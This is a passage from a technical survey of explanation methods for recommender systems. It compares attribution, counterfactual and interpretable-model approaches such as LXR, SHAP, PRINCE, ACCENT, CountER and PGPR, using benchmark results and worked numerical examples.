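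Two years later, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *From Top-1 to Top-K*, rebuilt LXR and ten other methods and tested them on 500 randomly chosen users per dataset. They deleted a tenth of each history at a time, highest-ranked actions first, and counted the share of steps at which the item was still recommended. With matrix factorisation on MovieLens, a public set of film ratings, LXR was better at finding the films that mattered: the item stayed in the top three for 13% of the steps under LXR, 15% under LIME-RS, a version of LIME for recommenders, and 18% under SHAP. LXR also led on the other two datasets. But LIME-RS was better at identifying the films that had little effect on the recommendation. When Nguyen and colleagues deleted the lowest-ranked films first, the item was still recommended at 60% of the steps under LIME-RS and only 50% under LXR.

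The SPINRec tests compared more methods on three recommenders: matrix factorisation, an autoencoder (which compresses a user's history and rebuilds it) and neural collaborative filtering (which adds a neural network to matrix factorisation). The table gives the average share of deletion steps at which the top MovieLens recommendation stayed in the top five, so lower is better.

| Method | Matrix factorisation | Autoencoder | Neural collaborative filtering |
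|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, estimated by clustering and sampling | 0.812 | 0.602 | 0.501 |
| Similarity to the recommended film | 0.646 | 0.412 | 0.263 |
| LIME-RS | 0.644 | 0.502 | 0.291 |
| LXR | 0.457 | 0.348 | 0.249 |
| SHAP, estimated from gradients | 0.431 | 0.340 | 0.210 |
| Integrated gradients, no sampled baselines | 0.418 | 0.236 | 0.211 |
| SPINRec | 0.410 | 0.189 | 0.185 |

The two SHAP rows estimate the same kind of quantity, yet one is the worst in the table and the other is close to the best. A poor result for "SHAP" may therefore be due more to the shortcut used to estimate Shapley values than to the values themselves. The second row ranks films by their similarity to the recommended one. This method uses no deletions or gradients, yet it matches or beats LIME-RS on all three models, which is more embarrassing for the field. SPINRec's lead should also be discounted, because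 SPINRec keeps whichever of its candidate attributions does best on a faithfulness metric and is then evaluated with metrics of the same kind.

Baklanov, Bogina and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Fidelity Metrics for Explainable Recommendations*, criticise tests that delete a fixed percentage of a user's history at each step. Deleting 10% removes two films from a 20-film history but 40 from a 400-film history, and nobody would read a 40-film explanation. Such tests also average over the whole history and mix actions that raised the item's score with actions that lowered it. Baklanov and colleagues propose deleting a small, fixed number of the actions that raised the score.

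By that stricter standard, short explanations do badly. When Barkan and colleagues deleted the two top-ranked films from MovieLens histories, the recommended item stayed in matrix factorisation's top five for at least 97.5% of users, whichever method ranked the films. After four deletions, it stayed there for 91% even with the best method. The corresponding figures for neural collaborative filtering were lower, at 86% and 64%. A label such as "because you watched these two films" would therefore usually fail a deletion test. The two films may still be the right ones to name, because the average MovieLens user in these datasets has about 95 films, and many of them can substitute for one another, as A and B do.

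Varasteh, McKinnie and Burke (2026), in *Counterfactual Profile Perturbations for Recommendation Explanations*, counted how many deletions it takes to push an item down ten places. With matrix factorisation on MovieLens, a version of LXR trained on top-ten recommendations needed 18 on average. Deleting the films whose embeddings were closest to the recommended film's took 12, and deleting the most popular films first took 36. On Pinterest data, the counts were 7, 5 and 14. The popularity ranking doesn't depend on the model, so it would fail a randomisation test, yet it needed only about twice as many deletions as LXR. A moderate score on a deletion test is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness unless the tester also reports the score of a ranking that doesn't depend on the model.

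Varasteh and colleagues go too far when they also dismiss insertion tests on the ground that starting from an empty history has no counterpart in a real explanation. In the three-film example, inserting a single film is what shows that A can support the recommendation by itself.

Methods with similar results often pick different films. Varasteh and colleagues compared the deletions chosen by LXR and by embedding similarity, using a measure that equals 1 for identical lists, and found averages from 0.16 to 0.36. They suggest that several sets of films can account for the same recommendation. If so, some of the disagreement between methods is harmless, but a platform that shows one set as "the reason" hides the others.

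### Histories the model never saw

Deleting items from a user's history may leave a history unlike anything in the training data, so a fall in the score could mean only that the model handles unfamiliar inputs badly. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) also shows that the ranking of attribution methods depends heavily on what the tester puts in place of a deleted input. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) replaces a deleted weather measurement with its average over the training data, a natural neutral value that films don't have.

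The objection is weaker for recommenders than for image models, because every new user has a short history. But some histories are still unusual, such as one that includes every film in a series except the third.

One remedy is to retrain the model for every deletion, which takes a great deal of computation. In *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution*, Pandey, Katariya and colleagues (2026), engineers at the bank Capital One, reduced the computation by training just two copies of each recommender. The first learned from complete histories and supplied the attributions. The second supplied the scores for the test, and it learned from histories with a random 5% of actions blanked out so that blanks would not be unfamiliar input. The engineers sorted each history by attribution, blanked out one twentieth at a time, and correlated each group's average attribution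 with the score that remained. A perfectly faithful method would come close to −1, and random rankings came out near 0.

With a convolutional network, integrated gradients scored −0.97 on histories of 100 short videos from Kuaishou, −0.91 on histories of 1,000 and −0.95 on MovieLens. LIME scored −0.58, −0.22 and −0.90 on the same three. Attention gave inconsistent results. In a plain transformer (a network built around attention), the raw weights scored −0.95 on MovieLens but +0.93 on the 100-video histories, meaning that the actions with the most attention mattered least. Multiplying the weights by gradients changed the score on the 100-video histories to −0.83, but the score on the 1,000-video histories was only −0.31. These results support both Jain and Wallace's warning and Wiegreffe and Pinter's view that attention is sometimes informative.

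Each of the high correlations comes from about 20 group averages over the whole test set, so it can hide failures for individual users. The second copy is also a different model from the first, so the test would miss a quirk found only in the first. The benchmark keeps the size of each action's attribution but drops its sign, so a high value shows that the action influenced the score but doesn't show whether it raised it. All the networks tested had fewer than a million parameters, while Meta's have trillions.

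### The impossibility theorems

A more fundamental objection is to the conclusions people draw from an attribution, even a perfectly computed one. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers methods with two properties. A method is complete if the inputs' shares add up to the difference between this output and the average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the share it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

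Suppose a model scores a golf video using only the minutes of golf a person watched last week. The score is 0.2 at zero minutes, rises to 0.8 at 30 and falls to 0.5 at 60, perhaps because heavy viewers have already seen the best videos. Completeness requires the attribution at 60 minutes to be 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, which is positive even though another minute of golf would lower the score. A second model whose score rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.5 gives the same attribution at 60 minutes, but there another minute would raise the score.

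Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs always exist if the family of models is rich enough, as neural networks are. For any behaviour near a person's actual inputs and any attribution value, some model has both. This is because completeness ties the attribution to the baseline, and a model can change far from the person's inputs while staying the same near them. Someone who sees only the attribution therefore has no guarantee of doing better than random guessing at telling whether raising an input would raise the score. In experiments on eight datasets of tables and images, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at this task. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on the simple tables, but no method did on the images.

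The theorems assume inputs that can take many values, such as minutes watched or days since the last visit. A film is either present or absent and can't be increased slightly, so the theorems don't apply to it directly. The practical warning still applies, since film A has a Shapley value of 0.3 even though deleting it changes nothing. The theorems also rule out only guarantees that hold for every possible model, so attributions may be more reliable for a particular trained recommender.

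Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the exact question and then running the model many times to answer it. For example, to find out how deleting a film from a user's history would change an item's score, one deletes the film and runs the model again. Repeating this for every action in a long history is far too slow for a live feed, but an engineer or auditor with a saved copy of the model can do it.

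*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single inputs fail even for very simple functions when inputs are correlated, and that attributions to groups of inputs can succeed. If A and B in the three-film example are treated as one group, "films from this series", deletion and Shapley values agree. Deleting the group lowers the score by 0.6, which is also its Shapley value, and both methods give C 0.1. In a history of thousands of actions, though, it is hard to know which ones belong together.

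### What engineers use attribution for

Engineers can tolerate these limits because they mostly use attribution to find things worth checking. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to choose between models and to spot untrustworthy classifiers, and Sundararajan and colleagues used integrated gradients to debug networks. If an attribution indicates that a recommender relies heavily on one odd signal, an engineer can remove the signal and measure the effect, so a misleading attribution wastes some time but does little other harm.

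Pandey and colleagues used attributions to check whether their models relied too much on recent actions. On MovieLens, recent films received most of the attribution, but on the Kuaishou data, integrated gradients did not favor recent actions. They also suggest using attributions to find accidental clicks and remove them from the training data, and to shorten long histories so that the live model runs faster.

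The inputs can also be whole parts of a system. *FairFRESH* (2026) describes a system that recommends foods to households, and uses Shapley values to divide the system's performance among its components. The pantry component received 40% of the total, about twice the taste component's share. The shares correlated at 0.76 with the loss from switching off each component alone. *FairFRESH* calls this limited evidence, because the test switches components off in the same way as the Shapley calculation.

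## What would have had to be different for another item to appear?

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have produced a different result, rather than dividing up a score. For recommenders, researchers usually look for the smallest set of a person's own past actions whose removal puts another item at the top of the list. A label built this way might read, "We recommended this thriller because you liked these two films. If you hadn't liked them, we would have recommended a comedy."

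Finding that set is a search problem. In the three-film example, the next film in the series scores 0.7. Suppose a rival film scores 0.5 whatever the history contains. Deleting A or B alone leaves the next film at 0.7, and deleting C alone leaves it at 0.6. Deleting A and B together cuts it to 0.1, so the rival is recommended instead. No single film and no other pair has this effect, so the explanation is A and B, even though leave-one-out attribution gave each of them a share of zero.

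The explanation also depends on the rival's score. If the rival scored 0.65, deleting C would be enough, and the label would show C, the film that contributes least to the recommendation by Shapley value.

Every subset of three films is easy to check by hand, but a real history has too many subsets to try, which is also the problem with computing Shapley values. One shortcut is to delete, at each step, the action whose removal lowers the score most. Against the rival at 0.5, it deletes C first and ends up deleting all three films.

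### PRINCE

*PRINCE* (Ghazimatin, Balalau and colleagues, 2019) gives a fast, exact way to answer this question for recommenders based on personalised PageRank. Such a recommender stores users, items, reviews and categories as points in a graph, with links from users to whatever they rated, bought or reviewed. An item's score is the share of time a walker would spend there if they started at the user, followed links at random, and had a 15% chance at each step of jumping back to the user. The system recommends the highest-scoring item that the user has no link to yet.

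Every walk from the user to an item must begin with one of the user's own actions. Each action i therefore makes its own contribution to the recommended item's lead over a rival:

dᵢ = wᵢ × [PPR(nᵢ, recommended item) − PPR(nᵢ, rival)]

Here wᵢ is the chance that the walker takes this link, and nᵢ is the point it leads to. PPR is the PageRank score for a walker based at nᵢ, in a graph without any of the user's actions. The recommended item stays ahead while the remaining actions' contributions sum to more than zero. Deleting one action doesn't change the relative sizes of the others' contributions, so the algorithm can sort the actions and delete the largest contributions first until the sum turns negative. It does this for each possible rival and keeps the smallest set of deletions. In a toy graph from the paper, one action contributes 0.095 and the other −0.022. Deleting the first leaves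 a negative sum, so the rival moves ahead.

Ghazimatin and colleagues tested PRINCE on samples from Amazon and the book site Goodreads, using 500 people with 10 to 100 actions each. When replacement items came from the original top five, the smallest sets of actions that had to be removed averaged 3.41 on Amazon and 1.66 on Goodreads. A simpler method, which deletes whatever contributes most to the recommended item and ignores the replacement, needed 4.62 and 2.19. Deleting the first link on the shortest path to the recommended item took 5.01 and 4.37. One person was recommended a baby stroller because of a single high rating for a storage cubby. Without that rating, a streaming device would have come first.

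### Influence functions

A neural recommender's output doesn't break down into separate contributions from each of the user's actions. One could search for the actions that mattered by deleting them from the training data, but the model would have to be retrained for every deletion tested. Influence functions estimate the effect of a deletion without retraining. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them from statistics to modern machine learning.

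Training looks for the parameters that minimise the average error over n records. If L(z) is the error on record z, then removing z changes an output f by approximately:

f(without z) − f(with z) ≈ (1/n) × ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) measures how much the error on record z changes as each parameter changes. The Hessian matrix H holds the curvature of the average error, which determines how strongly the records together limit a shift in the parameters. Multiplying by ∇f converts the shift in parameters into a shift in the output.

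A model with one parameter might predict that everyone will give a film its average rating. Suppose ten people have rated the film, the average is 3, and one of them gave it a 5. If the error is half the squared difference, the curvature is 1 and the gradient for that rating is 3 − 5 = −2. The formula predicts that removing the rating changes the average by −0.2. The true change is −0.22, because the other nine ratings average 2.78. With 100 ratings the estimate is almost exact, but with three it is −0.67 when the true change is −1. This inaccuracy with few ratings is a problem for recommenders, because a user's embedding depends heavily on that user's own actions, which may be few.

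Koh and Liang compared their estimates with actual retraining on images of handwritten digits and found a close match for logistic regression, a simple model with one best setting of its parameters. The derivation assumes that the error surface is shaped like a bowl and that training has reached the bottom. Deep networks usually violate both assumptions. Koh and Liang also got good estimates for a neural network, but Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) point out in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* that it had only 2,600 parameters.

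Basu and colleagues trained small networks on measurements of iris flowers and compared two rankings of the training records, one from influence functions and one from retraining. The rankings had a correlation of 0.97 when training included a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. In another test, widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Deeper networks also gave worse estimates because their error surfaces curved more sharply, so an estimate based on one point of the surface became inaccurate at a shorter distance from it.

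Retraining is also an imperfect standard. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the same data can produce different models, because training starts from random numbers and takes the records in random order. Removing a record therefore changes a range of possible outputs rather than a single one. *f-INE* (2025) reports that influence scores vary when only the order of the data changes. For a recommender retrained every hour, the question "what if you had never watched this?" may not have a single answer.

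Mlodozeniec and colleagues also partly defend influence functions by deriving them without assuming a bowl-shaped error surface, which helps explain why the estimates are sometimes useful in deep networks. According to *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), the estimates for neural networks correspond better to a different quantity, roughly the effect of removing a record while keeping the network close to its current parameters and predictions. That can help an engineer find mislabeled data, but a counterfactual label is meant to state what would have had to be different for another item to appear.

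### ACCENT

*Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Recommenders* (Tran, Ghazimatin and Saha Roy, 2021) uses influence functions to extend PRINCE's approach to neural networks. Its method, ACCENT, estimates how much removing each past action would change the gap between the recommended item's score and a rival's. ACCENT then removes actions, starting with those that narrow the gap most, until the estimated gap closes. It repeats this for every rival on a short list and keeps the smallest set of removed actions.

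The tests used 452 MovieLens users and two recommenders, neural collaborative filtering and a newer model that also uses relations between films. Tran and colleagues retrained each model without the films that ACCENT had named, then checked whether the predicted rival came first. When rivals were drawn from the top five, it did in 57% of cases for the first recommender, with explanations averaging 4.7 films, and in 82% for the second, with explanations averaging 2.8. Ranking films only by their influence on the recommended film was right nearly as often, at 56% and 82%, but its explanations averaged 8.0 and 4.2 films. Attention weights, which only the second recommender has, were right 77% of the time with an average of 3.6 films. ACCENT's main advantage over plain influence scores is therefore its shorter explanations.

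For neural collaborative filtering, 43% of the explanations predicted a replacement that didn't happen. Tran and colleagues give two reasons. To save computation, the estimate assumes that removing an action changes only the embeddings of the user and item involved. ACCENT also adds up the effects of single actions, which can overstate their joint effect and make the search stop too early. They suggest retraining the model to check each explanation and adding more actions if the explanation fails, which would take a lot of computation on a large platform. *On the Relationship Between Counterfactual Explainer and Recommender* (2022) also warns that this kind of search can produce smaller sets with more errors.

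Adding up single effects can also understate the joint effect. If retraining behaved like the three-film example, A and B would each have an influence of 0, and C would have 0.1. The total would be less than the gap of 0.2, so ACCENT would find no explanation, even though removing A and B together would make another item appear. *Under the Influence* (2026) lists missed group effects among the general weaknesses of influence functions.

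### Removing an input and removing a training record

A past action can affect a recommendation as part of the history the model reads when the person opens the app, as one of the training records that set the model's parameters, or both. If the user in the earlier training example later deletes the missed click, the model no longer reads it, but the item's embedding stays where that click moved it.

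An explanation can be right about one kind of removal and wrong about the other. Nguyen and colleagues tested PRINCE and ACCENT on matrix factorisation with the parameters held fixed. Deleting the actions these methods selected pushed the item out of the top three or five in only 11% to 27% of cases, compared with 65% to 81% for LXR. These results don't show that LXR is better at ACCENT's task, because ACCENT selects actions for their effect on training and stops when another item takes first place, which may leave the original item in second. ACCENT also deleted only about one film per MovieLens user, while LXR deleted about 11.

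Removing a record's effect on the parameters is called unlearning. *LEGO* (2025) distinguishes exact unlearning, which is meant to give the same result as retraining from scratch without the record, from approximate unlearning, which estimates the record's influence and adjusts the parameters to cancel it. Errors in that estimate can carry over into the adjusted parameters.

A label should therefore specify which removal it describes. "If you delete this film now" changes only the model's input, so the platform can test it by running the model again. "If you had never watched this film" also changes the training data, and even full retraining doesn't quite test it, because without that film the recommender might have suggested other things afterwards, and the rest of the person's history would be different.

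### Changing the item

*Counterfactual Explainable Recommendation* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2021) changes the item and leaves the user's history alone. Its method, CountER, looks for the smallest drop in a product's qualities that would remove it from the recommendations. In the paper's example, a shopper weights screen, battery and price at 4, 5 and 3, and Phone A rates 4.5, 3 and 3 on them, for a total of 18 + 15 + 9 = 42. A label based on the largest term would name the screen, although Phone A has the worst screen of all the phones. CountER names the battery, because lowering its rating from 3 to 2.1 would remove the phone from the list.

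If Δ is the list of reductions, CountER tries to minimise:

‖Δ‖² + γ × (number of qualities changed)

The first term is the sum of the squared reductions, and γ sets the penalty for naming another quality. The changed item must also score no higher than the first item that missed the list. The program replaces the count and this condition with approximations that are easier to optimise, so it has to check afterwards that the item dropped out of the list.

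Tan and colleagues took the qualities from reviews on Yelp and in four Amazon categories, then trained a small neural recommender on them. They measured necessity, which is how often an item leaves the top five when the recommender ignores the named qualities, and sufficiency, which is how often it stays when the recommender uses only those qualities. On Yelp, CountER scored 99.9% for necessity and 94.1% for sufficiency. A2CF, which names the qualities that best match the user's tastes, scored 41.4% and 98.3%. CountER scored lower on Kindle books, at 64.0% and 79.2%.

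They also compared the explanations with what users had praised in their reviews. On Yelp, only 6.7% of the qualities CountER named were ones the user had praised. The explanations nearly always passed the necessity test, but they seldom matched the reasons users gave.

Yu (2025), in *Comparative Explanations via Counterfactual Reasoning in Recommendations*, points out another problem, using similar numbers for headphones. Headphone A rates 4.5 for battery, 3 for comfort and 3 for price, which again makes 42, and headphone B totals 40. Lowering A's comfort to 2.5 puts B ahead, so CountER would name comfort, even though B is more comfortable. Yu's method, CoCountER, instead swaps the two products' ratings for a quality. Suppose B rates 5, 3.4 and 1. Swapping comfort raises A's total to 44, but swapping price lowers it to 36 and raises B's to 46, so A ranks above B because of its price.

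In Yu's tests on three Amazon categories, CoCountER raised necessity from about 0.5 to about 0.75 and also improved sufficiency. But it recovered fewer of the qualities users had mentioned, with recall on music falling from 0.176 to 0.123. CountER's necessity score for electronics was 0.51 in these tests and 0.97 in its own paper, which used a different sample and a much shorter list of qualities, so such scores are comparable only within one experiment.

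Both methods need a recommender that takes named qualities as input, but many large platforms feed their models ID numbers and long histories. The explanations are also more useful to sellers and engineers than to shoppers, who can't change a phone's battery.

### Why this item and not that one?

*Why This, Not That?* (Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues, 2026) makes the same kind of comparison using the user's history. It extends LXR by training a network to find past items whose removal would reverse the order of two recommendations. In one example, *Alien* ranks above *Braveheart* because the history contains *Halloween*, *Forbidden Planet* and *Brazil*.

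Most explanations were much longer. With matrix factorisation on MovieLens, the method reversed 80% of the pairs by deleting an average of 24 films. ACCENT reversed 68% with an average of 28 deletions, and deleting the most popular films first reversed 56% with an average of 50. On Yahoo's music data, the method reversed 81% of the pairs with an average of only 7 deletions. These averages exclude the pairs that a method failed to reverse.

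Some reversals may be impossible. Varasteh and colleagues doubt that any realistic change to one person's history would make a recommender for a general American audience rank the Iranian art film *A Taste of Cherry* above *Barbie*. Popular items also appear in many of the explanations, and an explanation such as "if you had never watched *Star Wars*" may be true of the model but not very informative to a viewer. When the researchers excluded the most popular 15% of items from the explanations, the share of Yahoo pairs they could explain fell from 87% to 24%.

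Varasteh and colleagues suggest summarising long sets, for example as "25 Marvel action films". *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* (2026) gives the deleted items to a language model, which writes such a summary. The summary needs to be tested separately, because it can be misleading even when the list of items is correct.

### Actions people can undo

Ghazimatin and colleagues argue that explanations should name the user's own actions because those are the only part of the graph the user controls. In their survey of 500 online workers, 70% found such explanations more useful than a chain of links through other people and products. But the survey described explanations based on the user's actions as giving users control over their recommendations, which may have influenced the answers. In a separate test, workers rated usefulness from 1 to 3, and PRINCE's explanations averaged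 1.91, compared with 1.78 for the chains. Most of PRINCE's explanations named a single action, and for those the advantage was not statistically significant.

Control also depends on what the platform lets people do. Someone may be able to delete a film from their history, but they can't undo a shoe purchase, and they can hide it from the recommender only if the platform allows it. Even when they can delete films, deleting 24 of them to change one recommendation is hardly practical.

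The privacy benefit is clearer. About three quarters of the surveyed workers objected to explanations that would expose them to others, or wanted anonymity. PRINCE's explanations list only the user's own actions, so they don't reveal other people's purchases. Other people's behaviour still affects the result, because the walker also follows their links, but the explanation treats those links as fixed.

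In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on a graph-based recommender trained on MovieLens, a method that could also delete other people's actions pushed the item out of the top three 89% of the time, but it deleted an average of 9,785 interactions. No user could read that list or act on it. Privacy is harder to protect when several people share a recommendation. *Explaining Group Recommendations via Counterfactuals* (2026) deletes items from the whole group's history, so an explanation may reveal what another member watched.

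### Several answers, and causes outside the history

Several sets may tie for smallest. Suppose the model gave the extra 0.6 only to people who had seen both A and B. Deleting either one would then put the rival, at 0.5, ahead, so "because you watched A" and "because you watched B" would be equally correct. PRINCE returns one smallest set, and Ghazimatin and colleagues don't consider it a problem that there may be others. That is reasonable for someone who only wants a different recommendation. But a platform could pick the more flattering explanation and leave out the other, so an auditor should ask for all of them.

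The search also covers only the candidate replacements it is given. PRINCE and ACCENT usually take these from the top 5 to 20 recommendations, so neither can show what would have made an item appear if retrieval had left it out.

In advertising, the smallest change may be to a bid. The losing ad in the earlier auction would have won if the winning advertiser had bid less than $2.75 instead of $4, or if the losing advertiser had bid more than $15 instead of $10. Deleting some of the user's past actions might also have reversed the result, by lowering the winning ad's estimated action rate from 4% to below 2.75%. A search limited to the user's history could find only those actions, so the resulting label could be accurate but omit that a lower bid from one advertiser would have changed the ad.

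## Can a recommender be built so that its reasons can be read?

Attributions and counterfactual explanations are usually post-hoc, meaning that engineers train a model without considering whether people can read it, and someone later runs further calculations to explain its outputs. Engineers can instead design a recommender whose own calculation is the explanation. If a score is the sum of ten terms, each for a film the person has watched, those terms are the reason for the score, and nobody has to estimate that reason afterwards.

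The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that an explanation that matched a model in every case would make the model unnecessary. An explanation that doesn't match is wrong in some cases, and its readers can't tell which. She also argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate, because when many models predict about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple. One of her examples is COMPAS, proprietary software that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. A few rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well.

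The first argument holds against explanations that stand in for a model, such as LIME's linear formula, but not against a counterfactual explanation, which is a single claim about one output and can be entirely true. The second argument is about accuracy, and many engineers disagree with it. *Explainable Recommendation*, a doctoral thesis (Zhang, 2017), describes their dilemma between simple models, which are easy to explain but don't predict well enough, and embedding models, which predict well but are hard to explain. Rudin's claim is strongest for data with meaningful columns, such as age, but many of a recommender's inputs are bare ID numbers.

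### Neighbours and linear models

A nearest-neighbour recommender compares items by their audiences. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, give a standard formula for the similarity of items i and j:

sᵢⱼ = (rᵢ · rⱼ) / (‖rᵢ‖ × ‖rⱼ‖ + h)

The list rᵢ has a 1 for each person who watched item i and a 0 for everyone else. The dot product counts the people who watched both items, and the length ‖rᵢ‖ is the square root of the number who watched item i. When h is zero, the formula is the cosine. Suppose 400 people watched film P, 100 watched film Q, and 80 watched both. If h is 50, the similarity is 80 / (20 × 10 + 50) = 0.32. Two films whose only viewers are the same two people would have a cosine of 1, but an h of 50 reduces their similarity to 2/52, or about 0.04.

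In the simplest version, a film's score is the sum of its similarities to the films in the person's history. If someone has watched P, whose similarity to Q is 0.32, and another film whose similarity to Q is 0.10, Q scores 0.42. "Because you watched P" then accounts for 0.32 of that score. If the similarities stay fixed, deleting P from the history lowers the score by exactly 0.32, which is also P's Shapley value. Anyone with the viewing records can check the similarity of 0.32 by counting three groups of people, but they can't check a position in an embedding this way.

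A neighbourhood model has the same limitation as LIME's linear formula, because a sum can't express that either of two films is enough. In the three-film example, it would add the similarity scores for A and B, so a person who had seen both would get a higher score than someone who had seen only one.

SLIM, a linear item-to-item model, also scores a film by adding up weights from the films a viewer has watched, but it learns those weights by regression. For each film, training finds the weights on the other films that best predict who watched it, while penalties push many of them to zero. These weights are harder to justify than counts of shared viewers because each one depends on the other films in the regression. If nearly everyone who watched A also watched B, the model would predict about as well with the weight on A, on B or split evenly between them. The split then depends on the penalties,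 so "because you watched A" may reflect an engineer's choice of penalty more than anything viewers did.

With either method, the label gives the complete reason only if it includes every term in the sum. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tried neighbourhoods of 5 to 800 items, and a label that named one film out of hundreds could leave out most of what made up the score.

A site can also attach the same label to a model that doesn't work this way. A survey also called *Explainable Recommendation* (2018) links similar-item explanations to neighbourhood methods, but Zhang notes that most shopping sites give reasons such as "other customers also bought this" that have nothing to do with the model they use. The survey also describes a compromise called explainable matrix factorisation. It adds a term to the training objective that pulls a user's embedding towards items that many similar users bought.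 This makes the label "many users similar to you bought this" true more often, but the score is still a dot product of unnamed numbers.

### Named product aspects

Product reviews often contain reasons in the customers' own words. *Explicit factor models for explainable recommendation based on phrase-level sentiment analysis* (2014) introduced a recommender that uses them, and Zhang's thesis sets out the details. A program first searches the reviews for aspects of a product and opinions about them. If a reviewer likes a phone's looks but finds its battery life short, the program records one positive and one negative opinion. The program found 96 aspect words in Yelp reviews, and human checkers accepted 93% of them.

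The program then fills in two tables on a scale from 1 to 5. One estimates how much each user cares about each aspect, based on how often they mention it: one mention gives 2.8 and three give 4.6. The other rates each product on each aspect, based on how many reviews mention it and how positive they are. Most cells are empty at first, so the model fills them in by matrix factorisation, fitting both tables and the star ratings together. The final score, with the weights that Zhang used, is:

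Score = 0.85 × [sum of (care × quality) over the user's top k aspects] / 5k + 0.15 × predicted star rating

Suppose k is 2. A shopper's care score is 5 for battery and 3 for screen, and a phone rates 4 for battery and 4.5 for screen. Multiplying each pair and adding the results gives 20 + 13.5 = 33.5, which is divided by 10 to get 3.35. This figure has a weight of 0.85 and the predicted rating of 4 stars has a weight of 0.15, so the score is 2.85 + 0.60 = 3.45. The label follows a template saying that the shopper may be interested in a certain aspect and that the product does well on it. The program names whichever of the top k aspects has the highest quality rating, which here is the screen, although the battery contributed more to the score.

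In practice the sum is much longer. The ranking on Yelp was best with k at 45, though only slightly better than with k at 15. Many of the words are synonyms, and the 15 most common cover only seven concepts, so the label shows at best one of seven considerations.

Other parts of the score have no name. In the ranking tests, the predicted star rating came from 25 factors tied to the aspects and 40 hidden factors with no assigned meaning. Each of the 25 is a learned mixture of aspects, because 96 aspect words share them. The weight a factor gives battery life has the same explanation as any number in an embedding, which is that it made the predictions fit.

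Zhang also varied how much of the model was readable. With 100 factors in total, rating predictions on Yelp were most accurate when 35 were tied to aspects. The mixed model beat models with only hidden factors across a wide range of splits, so some readability improved accuracy. But tying too many factors to aspects made predictions worse, and Zhang's explanation is that the aspects in reviews don't cover everything people consider.

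Software that explains such a model can introduce further errors. Cornac, an open-source library, includes an explainer for explicit factor models that uses only the aspect factors, so its output doesn't reflect how much the hidden factors raised a rating. It also rescales each product's aspect ratings so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 5. A product that is poor in every respect therefore still gets a 5 for its best aspect.

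The labels were still persuasive. Zhang tested them with a browser plug-in on the Chinese shopping site JD.com. People who saw a named aspect and a word cloud clicked on 4.3% of the recommendations they looked at, versus 3.2% for those who saw "others also viewed" or no reason. The plug-in also advised against some products. Shoppers put these in their carts 2.5% of the time if they saw the reason and 16.4% if they didn't. These results are evidence that the reasons were plausible, but the experiment didn't test whether they were faithful.

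### Paths through a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as a product and its brand. *Reinforcement Knowledge Graph Reasoning for Explainable Recommendation* (Xian, Fu and colleagues, 2019) describes PGPR, a program trained to follow these links from a user to a product in at most three steps, and presents the route as the reason for the recommendation. In one example, a user had bought a shampoo whose reviews contained the word "nourish". Reviews of a conditioner also contained it, so the route runs from the user to the shampoo, to the word, and to the conditioner.

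The program learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward at the end of each walk. If the walk ends at a product i, the reward depends on this match with the user u:

f(u, i) = (u + p) · i + bᵢ

Here u and i are the embeddings of the user and the product, p is an embedding for the relation "purchased", and bᵢ is a learned number for the product. Dividing by the user's best match with any product and replacing negative results with zero gives a reward between 0 and 1. To make recommendations on most of the datasets, PGPR follows the 25 most probable first steps, five second steps from each, and one third step from each of those, for a total of 125 routes. If several routes reach the same product, PGPR shows the most probable one. It then ranks the products by reward.

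Xian and colleagues are only half right that the explanations "directly reflect how the decisions are generated". The reward depends on the user and the product but not on the route between them, so every route to the conditioner earns the same reward. The route faithfully shows how retrieval put the conditioner on the list of candidates, but it doesn't explain the conditioner's place on that list, which comes from a dot product of embeddings.

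The route is also one of many. On Amazon's beauty products, the search found about 60 valid routes per user to 37 products, or 1.6 routes per product, a low number because PGPR samples only 125 routes. Before Xian and colleagues filtered out uninformative words, the average user in this dataset had links to about 800 words from reviews, and the average product to about 1,500. The graph can therefore contain many routes to the same product that the search never tries. Xian and colleagues suggest offering more than one route to users who ask for details. This would help, but the extra routes would still come from the sample.

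People also decide in advance what can count as a reason. *Graph Reasoning for Explainable Cold Start Recommendation* (2024) points out that engineers must define the permitted route patterns by hand, which takes expert knowledge and becomes impractical for long routes.

PGPR was more accurate than the seven recommenders in its main comparison. On beauty products, 14.4% of users had bought at least one item in its top ten, compared with 12.8% for the best of the seven. But none of the seven was a nearest-neighbour method. Xian and colleagues also acknowledge that an earlier method, which matches embeddings directly and looks for a route afterwards, did slightly better than PGPR. Making the program find recommendations by following a route therefore seems to have reduced accuracy slightly.

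### Profiles in plain language

A recommender could also replace the user's embedding with a few sentences. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (2022) proposes profiles short and clear enough for a person to check and edit. One program writes the profile from ratings or past behaviour, and another recommends items from the profile alone. This restriction matters because, if the recommender also had the person's click history, the profile could be accurate and still leave out what decided the recommendation.

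Language models have made both steps practical. According to *SteerEval* (2026), a framework for testing how well such profiles can steer recommendations, most systems use a language model to write the profile from a person's history. Some then use a language model to choose the items, while others convert the profile into an embedding. Most studies have found these systems about as accurate as existing recommenders, and sometimes more so. They may be especially useful for people with little history.

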